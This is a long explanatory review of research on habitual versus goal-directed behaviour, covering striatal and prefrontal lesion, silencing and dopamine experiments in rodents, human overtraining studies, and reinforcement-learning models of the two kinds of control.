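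Long training may make an action insensitive to the value of its outcome because the habit takes over, even though the rat still knows that pressing brings food. Or that knowledge may itself fade, as Dickinson's account of steady pressing suggests. Killcross and Coutureau cautiously favor the first explanation. In their experiment, rats that were always goal-directed and rats that were always habitual learned to press equally fast, which suggests that both kinds of learning go on side by side from the start.

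Some researchers doubt that the infralimbic cortex stores the habit itself and suggest that it lets an established habit take control, perhaps by inhibiting the prelimbic cortex. This would fit a result in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, where rats with either prelimbic or infralimbic lesions learned a sequence of actions as well as intact rats. In an experiment cited in *Investigating habits*, researchers used light to control infralimbic neurons and found that the region also matters while the habit is forming.

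### How the infralimbic cortex might reach the dorsolateral striatum

If the infralimbic cortex and the dorsolateral striatum belong to one habit circuit, they must communicate, but Dolan and Dayan note that anatomists know of no fibers running from the first to the second. Within the rat's striatum, the rear part of the infralimbic cortex sends fibers mainly to the ventral striatum, and also to the lower part of the medial striatum. Dolan and Dayan list the ventral striatum, the amygdala, the substantia nigra and other areas of the cortex as possible relays.

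A relay through dopamine neurons would fit Faure and colleagues' result. Neurons in the ventral striatum project to dopamine neurons, some of which project to higher parts of the striatum. The infralimbic cortex could therefore influence dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum without a direct connection. Separately, *Investigating habits* cites an experiment in which habits depended on an interaction between the central nucleus of the amygdala and the dorsolateral striatum. The route between these two areas is also unknown.

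The infralimbic cortex may not need to reach the dorsolateral striatum to support habits. If it inhibits the prelimbic cortex, as Killcross and Coutureau proposed, it could weaken the goal-directed loop and leave the sensorimotor loop to control the action by default. The lesion data are compatible with the infralimbic cortex acting through either region.

### Silencing the circuit after a habit has formed

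Silencing a brain area after training can show whether an established habit still depends on it. In Coutureau and Killcross's second experiment, temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex made overtrained rats goal-directed again. This supports the idea that practice leaves goal-directed control intact but unused. The habits in this experiment came from extended training, whereas Yin, Knowlton and Balleine had used interval schedules to produce theirs.

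In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (2018), Barker, Glen and colleagues trained mice on schedules that promote either habits or goal-directed actions and recorded from infralimbic neurons. The neurons' activity reflected the outcome of a press when the mice were goal-directed but not when they pressed out of habit. Inhibiting the infralimbic cortex with light only at the moment of each press made the habitual mice sensitive again to a change in contingency.

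Haddon and Killcross (2011), in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex in rats*, taught rats two sets of rules, one for sounds and one for visual signals, in two different settings, with three times as much training on one set as on the other. When the rules called for conflicting responses, silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced the influence of the more practiced but inappropriate response. In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, however, silencing the area turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

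Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006), in *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, trained rats on interval schedules for ten days, until the rats pressed a lever fast and steadily for sucrose. They then switched the rats to an omission procedure, in which pressing delayed the sucrose. Rats with the dorsolateral striatum silenced were more sensitive to this change than control rats.

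Manusky and colleagues added a devaluation test. Their mice pressed with their heads held still, which lets researchers film the same neurons through a microscope over many days. The silencing experiment checked whether habits formed in this position use the same circuit as in freely moving animals. Mice given short and long training (27 in total, 14 male and 13 female) differed clearly in sensitivity to devaluation (F(1,25) = 29.57, p < 0.0001). In the omission session, which included 26 mice, the two groups also differed in presses (p = 0.0019) and rewards (p = 0.0002).

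For the silencing experiment, Manusky and colleagues injected a virus into the dorsolateral striatum on both sides of the brain before training. In some mice the virus made neurons produce the kind of artificial receptor that Peak and colleagues had used to quiet neurons with a drug, here clozapine N-oxide. In the others the virus produced only a fluorescent marker. All the mice trained with a normally working striatum and received the drug 30 minutes before each test. Because the control mice received it too, side effects of the drug cannot explain a difference between the groups. The devaluation test included 39 mice:

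| Training on the interval schedule | Dorsolateral striatum at the test | Valued versus devalued day | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | Working | p = 0.0006 | Yes |
| Two days | Silenced | p = 0.0004 | Yes |
| Seven days | Working | p = 0.26 | No |
| Seven days | Silenced | p = 0.0145 | Yes |

Among the mice with seven days of training, those with the striatum silenced had a lower devaluation index than the controls (p = 0.0047) and pressed less on the devalued day (p = 0.0004). An effect in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ, so the direct comparison between them matters more. The test of whether silencing had a larger effect after long training than after short training was barely significant (F(1,35) = 4.196, p = 0.048). The comparison of training lengths does not provide separate confirmation either, because its 27 mice included control mice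 from the silencing experiment.

The omission results were statistically stronger. Silencing reduced pressing in mice with long training, both during the session (p < 0.0001) and in the unrewarded test the next day (p < 0.0001), when the mice again received the drug. But an omission test counts any drop in pressing as flexibility, so mice that were just sluggish from the silencing would also have passed. The silenced mice licked as much as the others, so general sluggishness is less likely, but silencing could still have impaired pressing specifically. The devaluation test is more informative because a sluggish mouse would press less on both days, whereas these mice pressed less on the day when the Ensure they had been earning was devalued.

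### Why restored sensitivity is strong evidence

Suppose a mouse has been trained for seven days to press a lever for chocolate Ensure. It is then tested on two days, once after drinking its fill of chocolate and once after drinking its fill of vanilla. With its dorsolateral striatum silenced by a drug, it presses less on the chocolate day. The lever delivers nothing in either test, and the drug could not have taught the mouse that pressing brings chocolate, so the mouse must have learned this during training and remembered it. Long training had therefore left the mouse capable of goal-directed action, but activity that depended on the dorsolateral striatum had been preventing it from using that ability.

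When an animal loses an ability after brain damage, as rats did after the dorsomedial lesions, its knowledge may be gone or only inaccessible. An ability that appears when an area is silenced is easier to interpret, because silencing is much less likely to create an ability the animal did not have. The experiments done after training are therefore stronger evidence than the 2004 lesions, which could have prevented a habit from forming without showing that anything remained beneath an established one.

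The omission results support this argument less directly. For an hour, every press delays the Ensure, so a mouse may learn the new rule during the test. The devaluation test excludes this kind of learning, so the main evidence for preserved knowledge is the devaluation results from overtrained animals.

Researchers trained rats to press two levers for two different foods, which keeps pressing goal-directed. Stimulating the dorsolateral striatum on one side of the brain during the test made the rats less sensitive to devaluation, while stimulating the dorsomedial striatum had no such effect. This suggests that activity in the dorsolateral striatum can override goal-directed control even in rats whose training would not normally produce a habit.

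Silencing the dorsolateral striatum might also restore sensitivity by making the chamber seem less familiar, which could disrupt the habit. Habits depend on familiar situations, and a rat can press the same lever out of habit in one chamber and for its outcome in another. Giving the drug to control mice does not exclude this explanation, since their striatum kept working normally. Even under this explanation, the mice would still need to remember what the lever brings.

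The restored sensitivity does not show where that knowledge is stored or which circuit uses it. The dorsomedial striatum is the obvious candidate, but Manusky and colleagues silenced only the dorsolateral part. Silencing both parts in overtrained mice would test this. If the mice regained sensitivity when only the dorsolateral part was silenced but stayed insensitive when both were, the goal-directed loop would be the likely source of the recovered control.

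## Evidence against a clean division between the two circuits

Silencing the dorsolateral striatum makes overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again, which suggests that practice passes control of an action to that region. Over ten weeks of training, however, dopamine signals did not move from the lower and inner striatum to the outer striatum, contrary to a common assumption that such a shift drives the change in control. Other experiments have linked the dorsolateral striatum to flexible behavior and the dorsomedial striatum to habit formation.

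### Dopamine during habit formation

*Striatal dopamine signals are region specific and temporally stable across action-sequence habit formation* (van Elzelingen, Warnaar and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings of dopamine release in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum of rats as they practiced a sequence of actions. The signals in all three regions stayed stable over ten weeks. The ventral and dorsolateral signals did not differ between rats that formed a habit and rats that did not. In the dorsomedial striatum, release increased when habitual rats started the sequence and decreased when they completed it, while the other rats showed the opposite pattern.

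That difference could have been a result of the habit rather than its cause, so the researchers also used light to stimulate dopamine release in the dorsomedial striatum. The rats then formed habits faster. Van Elzelingen and colleagues conclude that dopamine there, not in the other two regions, determines how readily a rat forms a habit.

Seiler et al. (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*, reported a similar result for another kind of inflexibility. Mice poked their noses into a port for sucrose on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Early and late in training, the researchers ran a session in which each poke carried a one-in-three risk of a shock. Of 36 mice, nine accepted many shocks in both sessions, nine did so only in the later session, and 18 accepted few in either. Mice whose dorsomedial dopamine signal distinguished more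 sharply between rewarded and unrewarded pokes tended to accept more shocks (r = 0.53). Amplifying this signal made mice resistant to punishment sooner, and inhibiting it delayed this resistance. Amplifying dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum had no effect.

Resistance to punishment differs from habit, though. Seiler and colleagues also gave some of the mice an omission test, and the dorsomedial signal did not predict their performance on it (r = 0.1). Mice that accepted many shocks tended to take longer to adapt to omission, but the correlation (r = 0.42) was not significant. Only 20 mice on the interval schedule took the omission test, and a correlation in a sample that small must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the two kinds of inflexibility may still be related.

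A defender of two circuits can accept all of this, because measuring the dopamine released in a region does not show what the region's neurons do. A steady signal can also have a growing effect. If every session strengthened a connection by 2 percent, the connection would be 2.7 times as strong after 50 sessions. The ten-week recordings are therefore evidence against a moving dopamine signal, but they do not settle whether control moves. Similarly, stimulating the dorsomedial striatum while a habit forms does not show which region drives the habit afterwards.

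Other dopamine experiments fit the older account better. In *Characterization of striatal dopamine projections across striatal subregions in behavioral flexibility*, Van der Merwe, Nadel and Copes-Finke (2023) let mice press one of two levers to stimulate their own dopamine fibers, then reversed the levers' roles to test how the mice coped. They concluded that dopamine in the dorsomedial and ventral striatum helps goal-directed responding, while dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum supports more inflexible responding. In their task the stimulation was itself the reward, whereas van Elzelingen and colleagues' rats practiced a sequence, so the two results may concern different effects of dopamine.

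Recordings of neurons also cast doubt on the idea that habits move steadily from the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum. When rats learn a series of lever presses, some neurons in the upper striatum come to fire at its start and end, and earlier work found more of them in the dorsolateral part. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019) reports that this difference between the two regions fades with long practice in rats, whereas a steady shift should make it larger.

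### Speed and flexibility

The dorsolateral striatum also affects how vigorously an animal moves. Crego, Amaya and colleagues (2024), in *A role for the dorsolateral striatum in prospective action control*, cite earlier experiments in which disrupting the region or its dopamine supply made performance slower and more variable, and stimulating the region at the start of an action made the action faster. Such slowing could look like flexibility in an omission test, but it cannot explain the fall in the devaluation index that Manusky and colleagues found.

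How the region affects vigor is unclear, and brief changes in dopamine may not explain it. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions* reports that one-second boosts of striatal dopamine at the start of a trial did not change how vigorously six mice pressed a lever. The boosts were strong enough to reward the mice, and the same mice pressed harder when the task demanded it, so the measurement could have detected an effect.

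Crego and colleagues tested whether the dorsolateral striatum could also help an animal adapt. For seven days, every press earned their rats a reward. On the eighth day a reward took three presses, and the researchers used light to silence the region for one second, starting at the first press of each trial. Later they silenced it again on a day when the three-press rule still applied, on a day when the one-press rule returned, and on three days when food arrived regardless of pressing. Control rats received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein.

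On the first day of the three-press rule, the silenced rats took longer to finish the session and made fewer presses per reward. Crego and colleagues sorted presses into bouts, each ending when the rat checked the food tray. The ratio of one-press bouts to three-press bouts was roughly twice as high in the silenced rats as in the control rats (p = 0.012). The silenced rats kept checking for food after a single press, as the old rule had taught them, so they made fewer presses in all. This suggests that they had adapted less well than the control rats, even though they wasted fewer presses. When food came for free, they again favored single presses. Silencing slowed the rats after some rule changes and sped them up after others, so the region does not simply set an animal's pace.

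This is nearly the opposite of what Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found when they silenced the same region during omission. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict without ruling out the two-circuit account. A week of training in which every press is rewarded is unlikely to produce a habit in the strict sense, and Crego and colleagues tested the rats with rule changes instead of devaluation. The light also came on just as a rat would have been moving on to its second press, so it could have interrupted the sequence without affecting what the rat knew about the rule.

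One result counts against that last explanation. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum had little effect on the day when the three-press rule stayed in force, although the rats were making the same movements. The region seems to have mattered more while the rule was changing, which is hard to explain if it only triggers practiced responses. But learning to perform a new sequence of movements smoothly also involves organizing it, and a region could do this without predicting outcomes. The experiment shows that silencing the region can make rats less flexible, but not that the region plans.

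### How the two regions affect each other

A clean division would also mean that changing one circuit does not affect what the other does. *Unilateral stimulation of the dorsolateral striatum attenuates goal-directed action* (Hart and Balleine, 2024) reports that stimulating the dorsolateral striatum on one side weakened rats' goal-directed choice between two levers. Sensitivity to devaluation fell on both levers, not just the one on the side of the body opposite the stimulation, so the stimulation did more than pull the rats toward one side.

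Hart and Balleine also tested reinstatement. After a rat stops pressing because no pellets come, a free pellet usually makes it resume pressing the lever that used to deliver them. Stimulating the dorsolateral striatum weakened this effect too. Researchers generally don't count reinstatement as goal-directed, even though it depends on the dorsomedial striatum. The stimulation may therefore have interfered with several functions of the dorsomedial striatum without putting a habit in their place, rather than making the habit circuit strong enough to override goal-directed control, as a competition account holds.

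The dorsomedial striatum can also prevent habits without any change to the dorsolateral striatum. Compulsive disorders often involve inflammation in the striatum, and many researchers attribute them to overactive habits. Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025) studied such inflammation in *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*. They injected an inflammatory bacterial toxin into the posterior dorsomedial striatum of 23 rats and gave 18 others sham surgery. All the rats then pressed a single lever for sucrose on interval schedules, in two sessions a day for eight days. The team later used lithium chloride to give some rats in each group an aversion to sucrose.

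In the unrewarded test, sham rats with the aversion pressed about as much as those without it (p = 0.241), as the researchers had expected after this training. Inflamed rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it (p < 0.001). The most important comparison, whether devaluation affected the two groups differently, was only just significant (p = 0.043).

The inflamed rats were also more motivated. When the number of presses needed for each reward kept rising, they kept pressing longer before giving up. Wanting the sucrose more might explain why they were more sensitive to its loss. Abiero and colleagues reply that stronger motivation usually speeds up habit formation, so it should have made the inflamed rats less sensitive. This is reasonable, but it relies on other experiments because this one had no group with matched motivation.

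In a separate experiment, Abiero and colleagues kept rats only mildly hungry, which weakens goal-directed choice in healthy animals. Rats with inflammation preferred the lever for the valued food more strongly than sham rats did. Once all the rats were as hungry as in a standard experiment, the groups no longer differed. The inflammation thus seems to have preserved goal-directed control when mild hunger would normally weaken it.

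The result is odd because lesions of the same area abolish goal-directed control. Inflammation does not kill the area's neurons in large numbers, and neuron counts did not differ significantly between the groups. The inflamed rats did have more astrocytes, star-shaped cells that regulate nearby neurons. In brain slices, neurons from inflamed rats were less likely to fire than those from controls. If goal-directed control simply increased with activity in the dorsomedial striatum, the inflamed rats should have been worse at it.

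Abiero and colleagues then put an artificial receptor into astrocytes in the same area and activated it with a drug before each test. This brought nearby neurons closer to firing, though the recordings covered only seven cells from two rats. The 12 rats that had both the receptor and the drug no longer preferred the lever for the valued food. The control groups still did, though one only marginally (p = 0.054). Reinstatement, which lesions of the area abolish, remained intact. Abiero and colleagues suggest that goal-directed action depends on particular groups of striatal neurons firing in the right pattern, so a general change in excitability in either direction could affect it.

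These findings are still consistent with a special role for the posterior dorsomedial striatum in goal-directed control. But they undermine the simpler view that each region just increases or decreases one kind of behavior. They also make it harder to conclude that a disorder's symptoms are habits because the disorder involves the striatum.

### Overtraining people

Human experiments ought to show the same effect of practice as rat experiments. By 2018 only one had, the brain-scanning experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan describe. In it, 16 people trained for one day and 15 for three, pressing keys to earn two snacks. They then ate their fill of one snack and could press for either.

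De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them. Two experiments used Tricomi and colleagues' task, two used tasks in which people avoided a shock or a loud noise, and one used a computer task in which researchers tell participants that some outcomes no longer earn them anything. Each experiment had at least 24 people per group. A total of 16 people would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original study.

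For the first, they fitted 74 Cambridge students with electrodes on both wrists. A square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which the student could cancel by pressing a foot pedal. A square in the middle meant no shock. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and told the students that no shock could reach that wrist. A student who had formed a habit should have kept pressing the pedal when the square for that wrist appeared.

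Only 66 of the 99 trials required a press, whereas rats in Bouton's laboratory took about 360 rewarded presses to form a habit. Too little practice could explain this failure, but it is a less convincing explanation for the two failed experiments that repeated a task which had apparently worked before. Later attempts by other groups also failed.

Some researchers have suggested that most people in these experiments press out of habit almost from the start, so further practice adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests instead that the devaluation had not worked, and that the apparent habits were never there. Experimenters cannot force people to eat until they are sick of a snack, and participants may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for. In the paper's own experiment, which was planned and registered in advance, the researchers used money instead of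 food, and longer training again made no difference.

Group averages can hide differences between individuals. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which about a third of the participants pressed less for the devalued food than for the still-valued one, while two thirds pressed about equally for both. The average difference was still significant, so the usual analysis would have classed the whole sample as goal-directed.

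In the preprint *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 199 people as they learned to swipe left or right for gold or silver coins. The researchers then devalued one coin and measured the share of swipes aimed at the other. Scores clustered around 1, where a person swipes only for the valued coin, and around 0.5, where the person makes no distinction. The researchers classified people who scored below 0.648 as habitual.

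They then asked whether brain activity during training, before any devaluation, could predict which group a person would fall into. They built the prediction using data from 108 healthy people and tested it on 36 other healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients. Only the left posterior putamen, roughly the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, gave a reliable prediction.

When one habitual and one goal-directed person were picked at random, predictions from the putamen signal were right about which was which about 67 percent of the time in the new healthy people (p = 0.044) and 74 percent of the time in the patients (p = 0.001). Guessing would be right half the time. Johri and colleagues had removed differences in how fast people swiped. They had also excluded the few people who did not favor the still-valued coin when offered both, which addresses the objection about failed devaluation.

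This is useful evidence that the rat findings have some counterpart in people, but the prediction is modest. It also does not answer de Wit and colleagues, because everyone in the experiment had the same training, so it could not show that practice creates habits. Another preprint, *Cortico-striatal white-matter connectivity*, compared brain wiring with performance on the computer task in 205 young adults. Stronger connections between the striatum and the front of the cortex went with better goal-directed performance, but the study found no matching evidence for a habit system that limits it.

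### Defining habit by a missing effect

Much of this disagreement arises because researchers infer a habit when pressing does not drop after devaluation. De Wit and colleagues point out that most of these tasks cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, which could result from poor learning or inattention.

In Johri and colleagues' data, people who could say which swipe brought which coin were more likely to be goal-directed (p = 0.003). One would expect a habit to depend on knowing which swipe went with which cue, but this knowledge did not predict habitual responding (p = 0.704). Some people in the habitual group may simply have learned less about the outcomes.

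Small samples add to the problem. Suppose devaluation reduces pressing by an average of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the change across animals. An experiment with eight animals, each tested with both foods, would miss this effect about half the time at the usual significance threshold, and researchers might then report a habit. The test can also hide a real habit. Watson and colleagues note that an animal full of food may experience the test as a new situation, which could bring back goal-directed control.

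Watson and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still defend two systems. They argue that researchers can make behavior more habitual or more goal-directed by changing different parts of the brain. They also cite an experiment in which the same mice pressed the same kind of lever for the same pellets, but their pressing was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. A mouse that had never learned what the lever did would not have behaved that way.

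They also argue that two separate circuits can produce behavior that looks like a continuum. An animal might switch between habitual and goal-directed presses during a test. If 30 of a rat's 50 presses were habitual and the other 20 stopped after devaluation, it would press 50 times for the valued food and 30 times for the devalued one, giving a devaluation index of 30/(50 + 30), or 0.375. A rat with a single system that was only partly sensitive to value could get the same score, so an index in the middle of the range does not show which account is correct. Some theorists argue that habits come from repetition alone, without any stored value.

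### What the interventions support

The strongest evidence for two circuits comes from experiments that alter the brain and measure the effect on behavior. When researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained animals, the animals regained sensitivity to devaluation. Confusion or poor learning cannot explain this recovery, so it largely answers the objection that habit is only an absence of goal-directed control. The objection is stronger against the dorsomedial lesions, which abolish sensitivity, because confusion or poor learning could also cause that loss.

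Interventions also show that neither region has only one job. Stimulating dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum speeds up habit formation, inflaming the same area prevents it, and silencing the dorsolateral striatum can make rats keep following an old rule. The presence or absence of a habit is therefore poor evidence about which region is working normally. These findings do not overturn the double dissociation, because they come from different manipulations and mostly from different tasks.

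The human evidence is largely correlational. Activity in the posterior putamen predicts how people will respond to devaluation, but changing that activity might not change their habits. Parkinson's disease is closer to an intervention because it first kills the dopamine neurons that supply this area. Abiero and colleagues cite observations that people with the disease are overly goal-directed, which slows their responses. This agrees with the rat experiments, although the disease also inflames the striatum and damages many other parts of the brain.

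## What the two kinds of control compute

Experiments with lesions and drugs can show that a rat needs its dorsolateral striatum to press a lever out of habit, but not what calculation leads to the press. Most proposals for that calculation come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from rewards which actions to take.

The proposals are easiest to compare on a single example. A hungry rat has two levers. Pressing lever L brings a food pellet 8 times in 10, and pressing lever R brings a drop of sucrose 6 times in 10. Each reward is initially worth 1 to the rat. An experimenter then removes the levers and pairs pellets with illness until a pellet is worth 0. The rat then gets both levers back, but neither delivers a reward.

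### Predicted outcomes and stored values

Model-based control works out what an action is worth at the moment of choice. It multiplies the chance of each outcome by the outcome's present value and adds up the products:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Q(a) is the value of action a, P(o | a) is the probability that the action brings outcome o, and V(o) is the current value of that outcome. Before the illness, L is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and R is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Afterwards, L is worth 0.8 × 0 = 0 and R is still worth 0.6, so the rat switches to R without having pressed L since the pellets lost their value.

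Model-free control stores one number for each action and adjusts it after every press:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η × [r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward that followed the press, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. If η is 0.1 and the stored value of L is 0.8, a pellet raises the value to 0.82 and a press without a pellet lowers it to 0.72. Pellets follow 8 in 10 presses of L, so the small rises and larger falls cancel out on average, and the value stays near 0.8. The value of R settles around 0.6 in the same way. The rule has no term for pellets, so an illness away from the levers changes neither value, and the rat keeps choosing L.

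Animals do not always choose the better lever, so modelers usually make the chance of choosing an action proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where a larger β makes choices follow the values more strictly. With β = 5, the rat chooses L on 73 percent of presses before the illness. After the illness, this falls to 5 percent under model-based control and stays at 73 percent under model-free control. If the rat's overall press rate stays the same, its devaluation index is 0.06 under model-based control and 0.5 under model-free control.

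Those figures describe only the start of the test, because each unrewarded press lowers the model-free value of L. It falls from 0.8 to 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.58, so after three presses it is below the 0.6 stored for R. A model-free rat would soon press L less too, but it would do so just as fast if it still liked pellets.

Most real tasks involve a sequence of actions, because a rat that has pressed the lever must still go to the food tray. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, give the model-based rule for sequences:

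Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and "max" picks the best action available in s′. At the end of a sequence, Q is the chance that the outcome is rewarding. This calculation is a form of tree search because it follows the branching paths from each action.

The model-free rule for sequences is called temporal-difference learning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give a common version:

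Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This rule uses the stored value of the next step in place of the rewards still to come. If the rat tastes an unpleasant pellet in the tray, the value of going to the tray falls at once, but the value of pressing falls only as the rat keeps pressing.

### Which estimate controls the action

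Daw and colleagues asked why a brain would use both methods and how it would choose when they disagree. They proposed that each method is more accurate in different circumstances, and that the brain should rely on whichever estimate is less uncertain.

Tree search makes good use of experience because a new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every action leading to it. But searching many possible futures takes effort, so an animal has to take shortcuts. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Reading a stored value adds almost no noise, but learning that value takes more experience because information about the food moves back one step at a time. Both methods also assume the task may change, so old experience gradually counts for less and some uncertainty always remains.

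For each action, Daw and colleagues use whichever of the two estimates has the smaller variance. The variance measures uncertainty about the true chance of food. A rat that knew for certain that L yields food 8 times in 10 would have no such uncertainty, even though it could not predict the result of the next press.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how practice can shift control from tree search to the stored value. After n presses of L, an estimate of its 80 percent payoff has a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2/n, or 0.16/n. Suppose tree search adds a fixed 0.003 for noise, and the stored value learns only half as much from each press, so its variance is 0.32/n. After 30 presses, the variance is 0.0083 for the search and 0.0107 for the stored value. The search has the lower variance, so it controls the choice, and L is worth 0 after the illness. After 60 presses, the variances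 are 0.0057 and 0.0053, so the stored value controls the choice and L is still worth 0.8.

If only the latest 60 presses count, a rat with a single lever eventually acts on its stored value. A rat that divides its presses equally between two levers has only 30 recent presses on each, so it keeps relying on the search. Daw and colleagues' full simulations gave the same pattern, matching experiments in which rats with two actions for two foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. Their theory therefore predicts that the rat in the example would ordinarily switch to R, however long it had trained. It would stay with L only if something made the stored value more reliable than the search, such as the search becoming more demanding.

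The theory also predicts that actions close to the reward should stay goal-directed longer, because they need a shorter search. Daw and colleagues cite rats that went to the food tray less after devaluation, even after extensive training. They concede that this evidence is weaker because the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

Their account also gives a new explanation of why Dickinson and colleagues' rats had to eat pellets while less hungry before their pressing changed. The experience may have made the model-based estimate less uncertain, allowing it to take over from the stored value, rather than teaching the rats what pellets were then worth. If so, rats with a disabled habit system should not need the experience, although the usual explanation predicts that they would.

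The theory explains broad patterns, but Daw and colleagues did not try to match exact rates of pressing, and they had little evidence about where the brain might compare the uncertainties. Their basic rule requires both estimates before choosing between them, so the animal still has to plan. They suggest that an animal could instead make the comparison at each step of the search and switch to stored values once searching further is not worth the effort. Control would then be partly model-based and partly model-free even within a single choice.

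### Habits without stored values

In this theory, habits come from model-free learning. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this in 90 people recruited online, in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. On each trial, a person paid one cent to choose between two pictures. Each choice led to one second picture 70 percent of the time and to another 30 percent of the time, with the odds reversed for the other choice. The second picture sometimes paid out a coin. When a choice leads to its less usual picture and that picture pays, a model-free learner tends to repeat the choice because a reward followed it. A model-based learner tends to switch, because the other choice leads to that picture more often.

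After 200 trials, the researchers told participants that their container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. People whose earlier choices showed more model-based learning were better at refusing to pay for the worthless coins (p = 0.003). The strength of their model-free learning did not predict this (p = 0.945). The result supports the link between model-based learning and goal-directed action, but not the link between model-free learning and habit.

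Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits do not depend on value at all. In their model, taking an action strengthens the habit of taking it, whatever follows. In its simplest form, the rule is:

H(a) ← H(a) + α × [c(a) − H(a)]

H(a) is the strength of the habit, α is a learning rate, and c(a) is 1 if the rat has just taken action a and 0 if it has taken another. The rule has the same form as the model-free one but contains no reward. If the rat makes nine of every ten presses on L, H(L) approaches 0.9 and H(R) approaches 0.1, and devaluing the pellets changes neither value.

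On its own, such a rule would just repeat whatever the rat happened to do first. The model therefore combines it with goal-directed values, giving each action an overall drive:

D(a) = w × Q(a) + (1 − w) × H(a)

The weight w is the goal-directed system's share of control. After the illness, the drive toward L is 0.9 × (1 − w), and the drive toward R is 0.6 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w). They are equal when w is about 0.57. The rat prefers L below that value and R above it.

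In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which rewards change. Action A paid off half the time and action B never did, until the probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed values soon favored B, but the habit kept favoring A until the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently for some time. Habits learn from goal-directed choices too, because the rule counts every action regardless of which system chose it.

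Model-free control and habit by repetition both make the rat press L at the start of the test, so the devaluation result cannot distinguish them. Unrewarded presses could distinguish them, because each one lowers the model-free value of L but strengthens the habit of pressing it. Another experiment could reward presses on both levers 6 times in 10 but keep R out of reach most of the time. The model-free values would then be equal, but the rat would have a stronger habit of pressing L because it had pressed L more often.

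*Habits without values* reports that the model also explains why some reward schedules produce habits faster and why people and animals tend to repeat earlier choices. Two more recent modeling studies of human choices reach similar conclusions. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a tendency to repeat actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* concludes that habits grew only through repetition. Both infer this from how well different models fit people's choices, so neither directly shows what the brain stores.

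Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also note that brain signals fitting model-based and model-free learning have tended to appear in largely overlapping regions, mostly those that support goal-directed action. They suggest that both kinds of learning belong to one system that uses values, and that habits belong to another that does not. This would keep the distinction between habit and goal-directed circuits but change what each computes.

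### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

A brain that learned by repetition would need a signal for how unexpected an action was. This action prediction error is c(a) − H(a) in the habit rule. For the rat with habit strengths of 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R, it is 0.1 after a press of L and 0.9 after a press of R. It would be the same whether the press brought a good pellet, a bad one or nothing. The reward prediction error does depend on the outcome. After a press of L, it is 0.2 when a good pellet comes and −0.8 when nothing does.

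In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Mice heard a burst of tones and earned a reward by going to the correct port, left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Destroying this region before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

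Dopamine release in the tail rose when a mouse turned toward the opposite side of its body. The rise shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so the mice made a practiced movement in response to a new cue. A larger or smaller reward than expected did not change it significantly. Movement alone, novelty or salience did not consistently explain the whole pattern.

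Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulation. The light did not make them more likely to choose that side on the trials when it was on, so it seems to have affected learning rather than directly causing movements. Triggering the release when the mice learned the outcome of a choice had no such effect.

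In the researchers' simulations, a system that learned only from action prediction errors could not do the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A system with reward prediction errors learned it, and one with both learned faster. Similarly, in mice, silencing either type of projection neuron in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice chose correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

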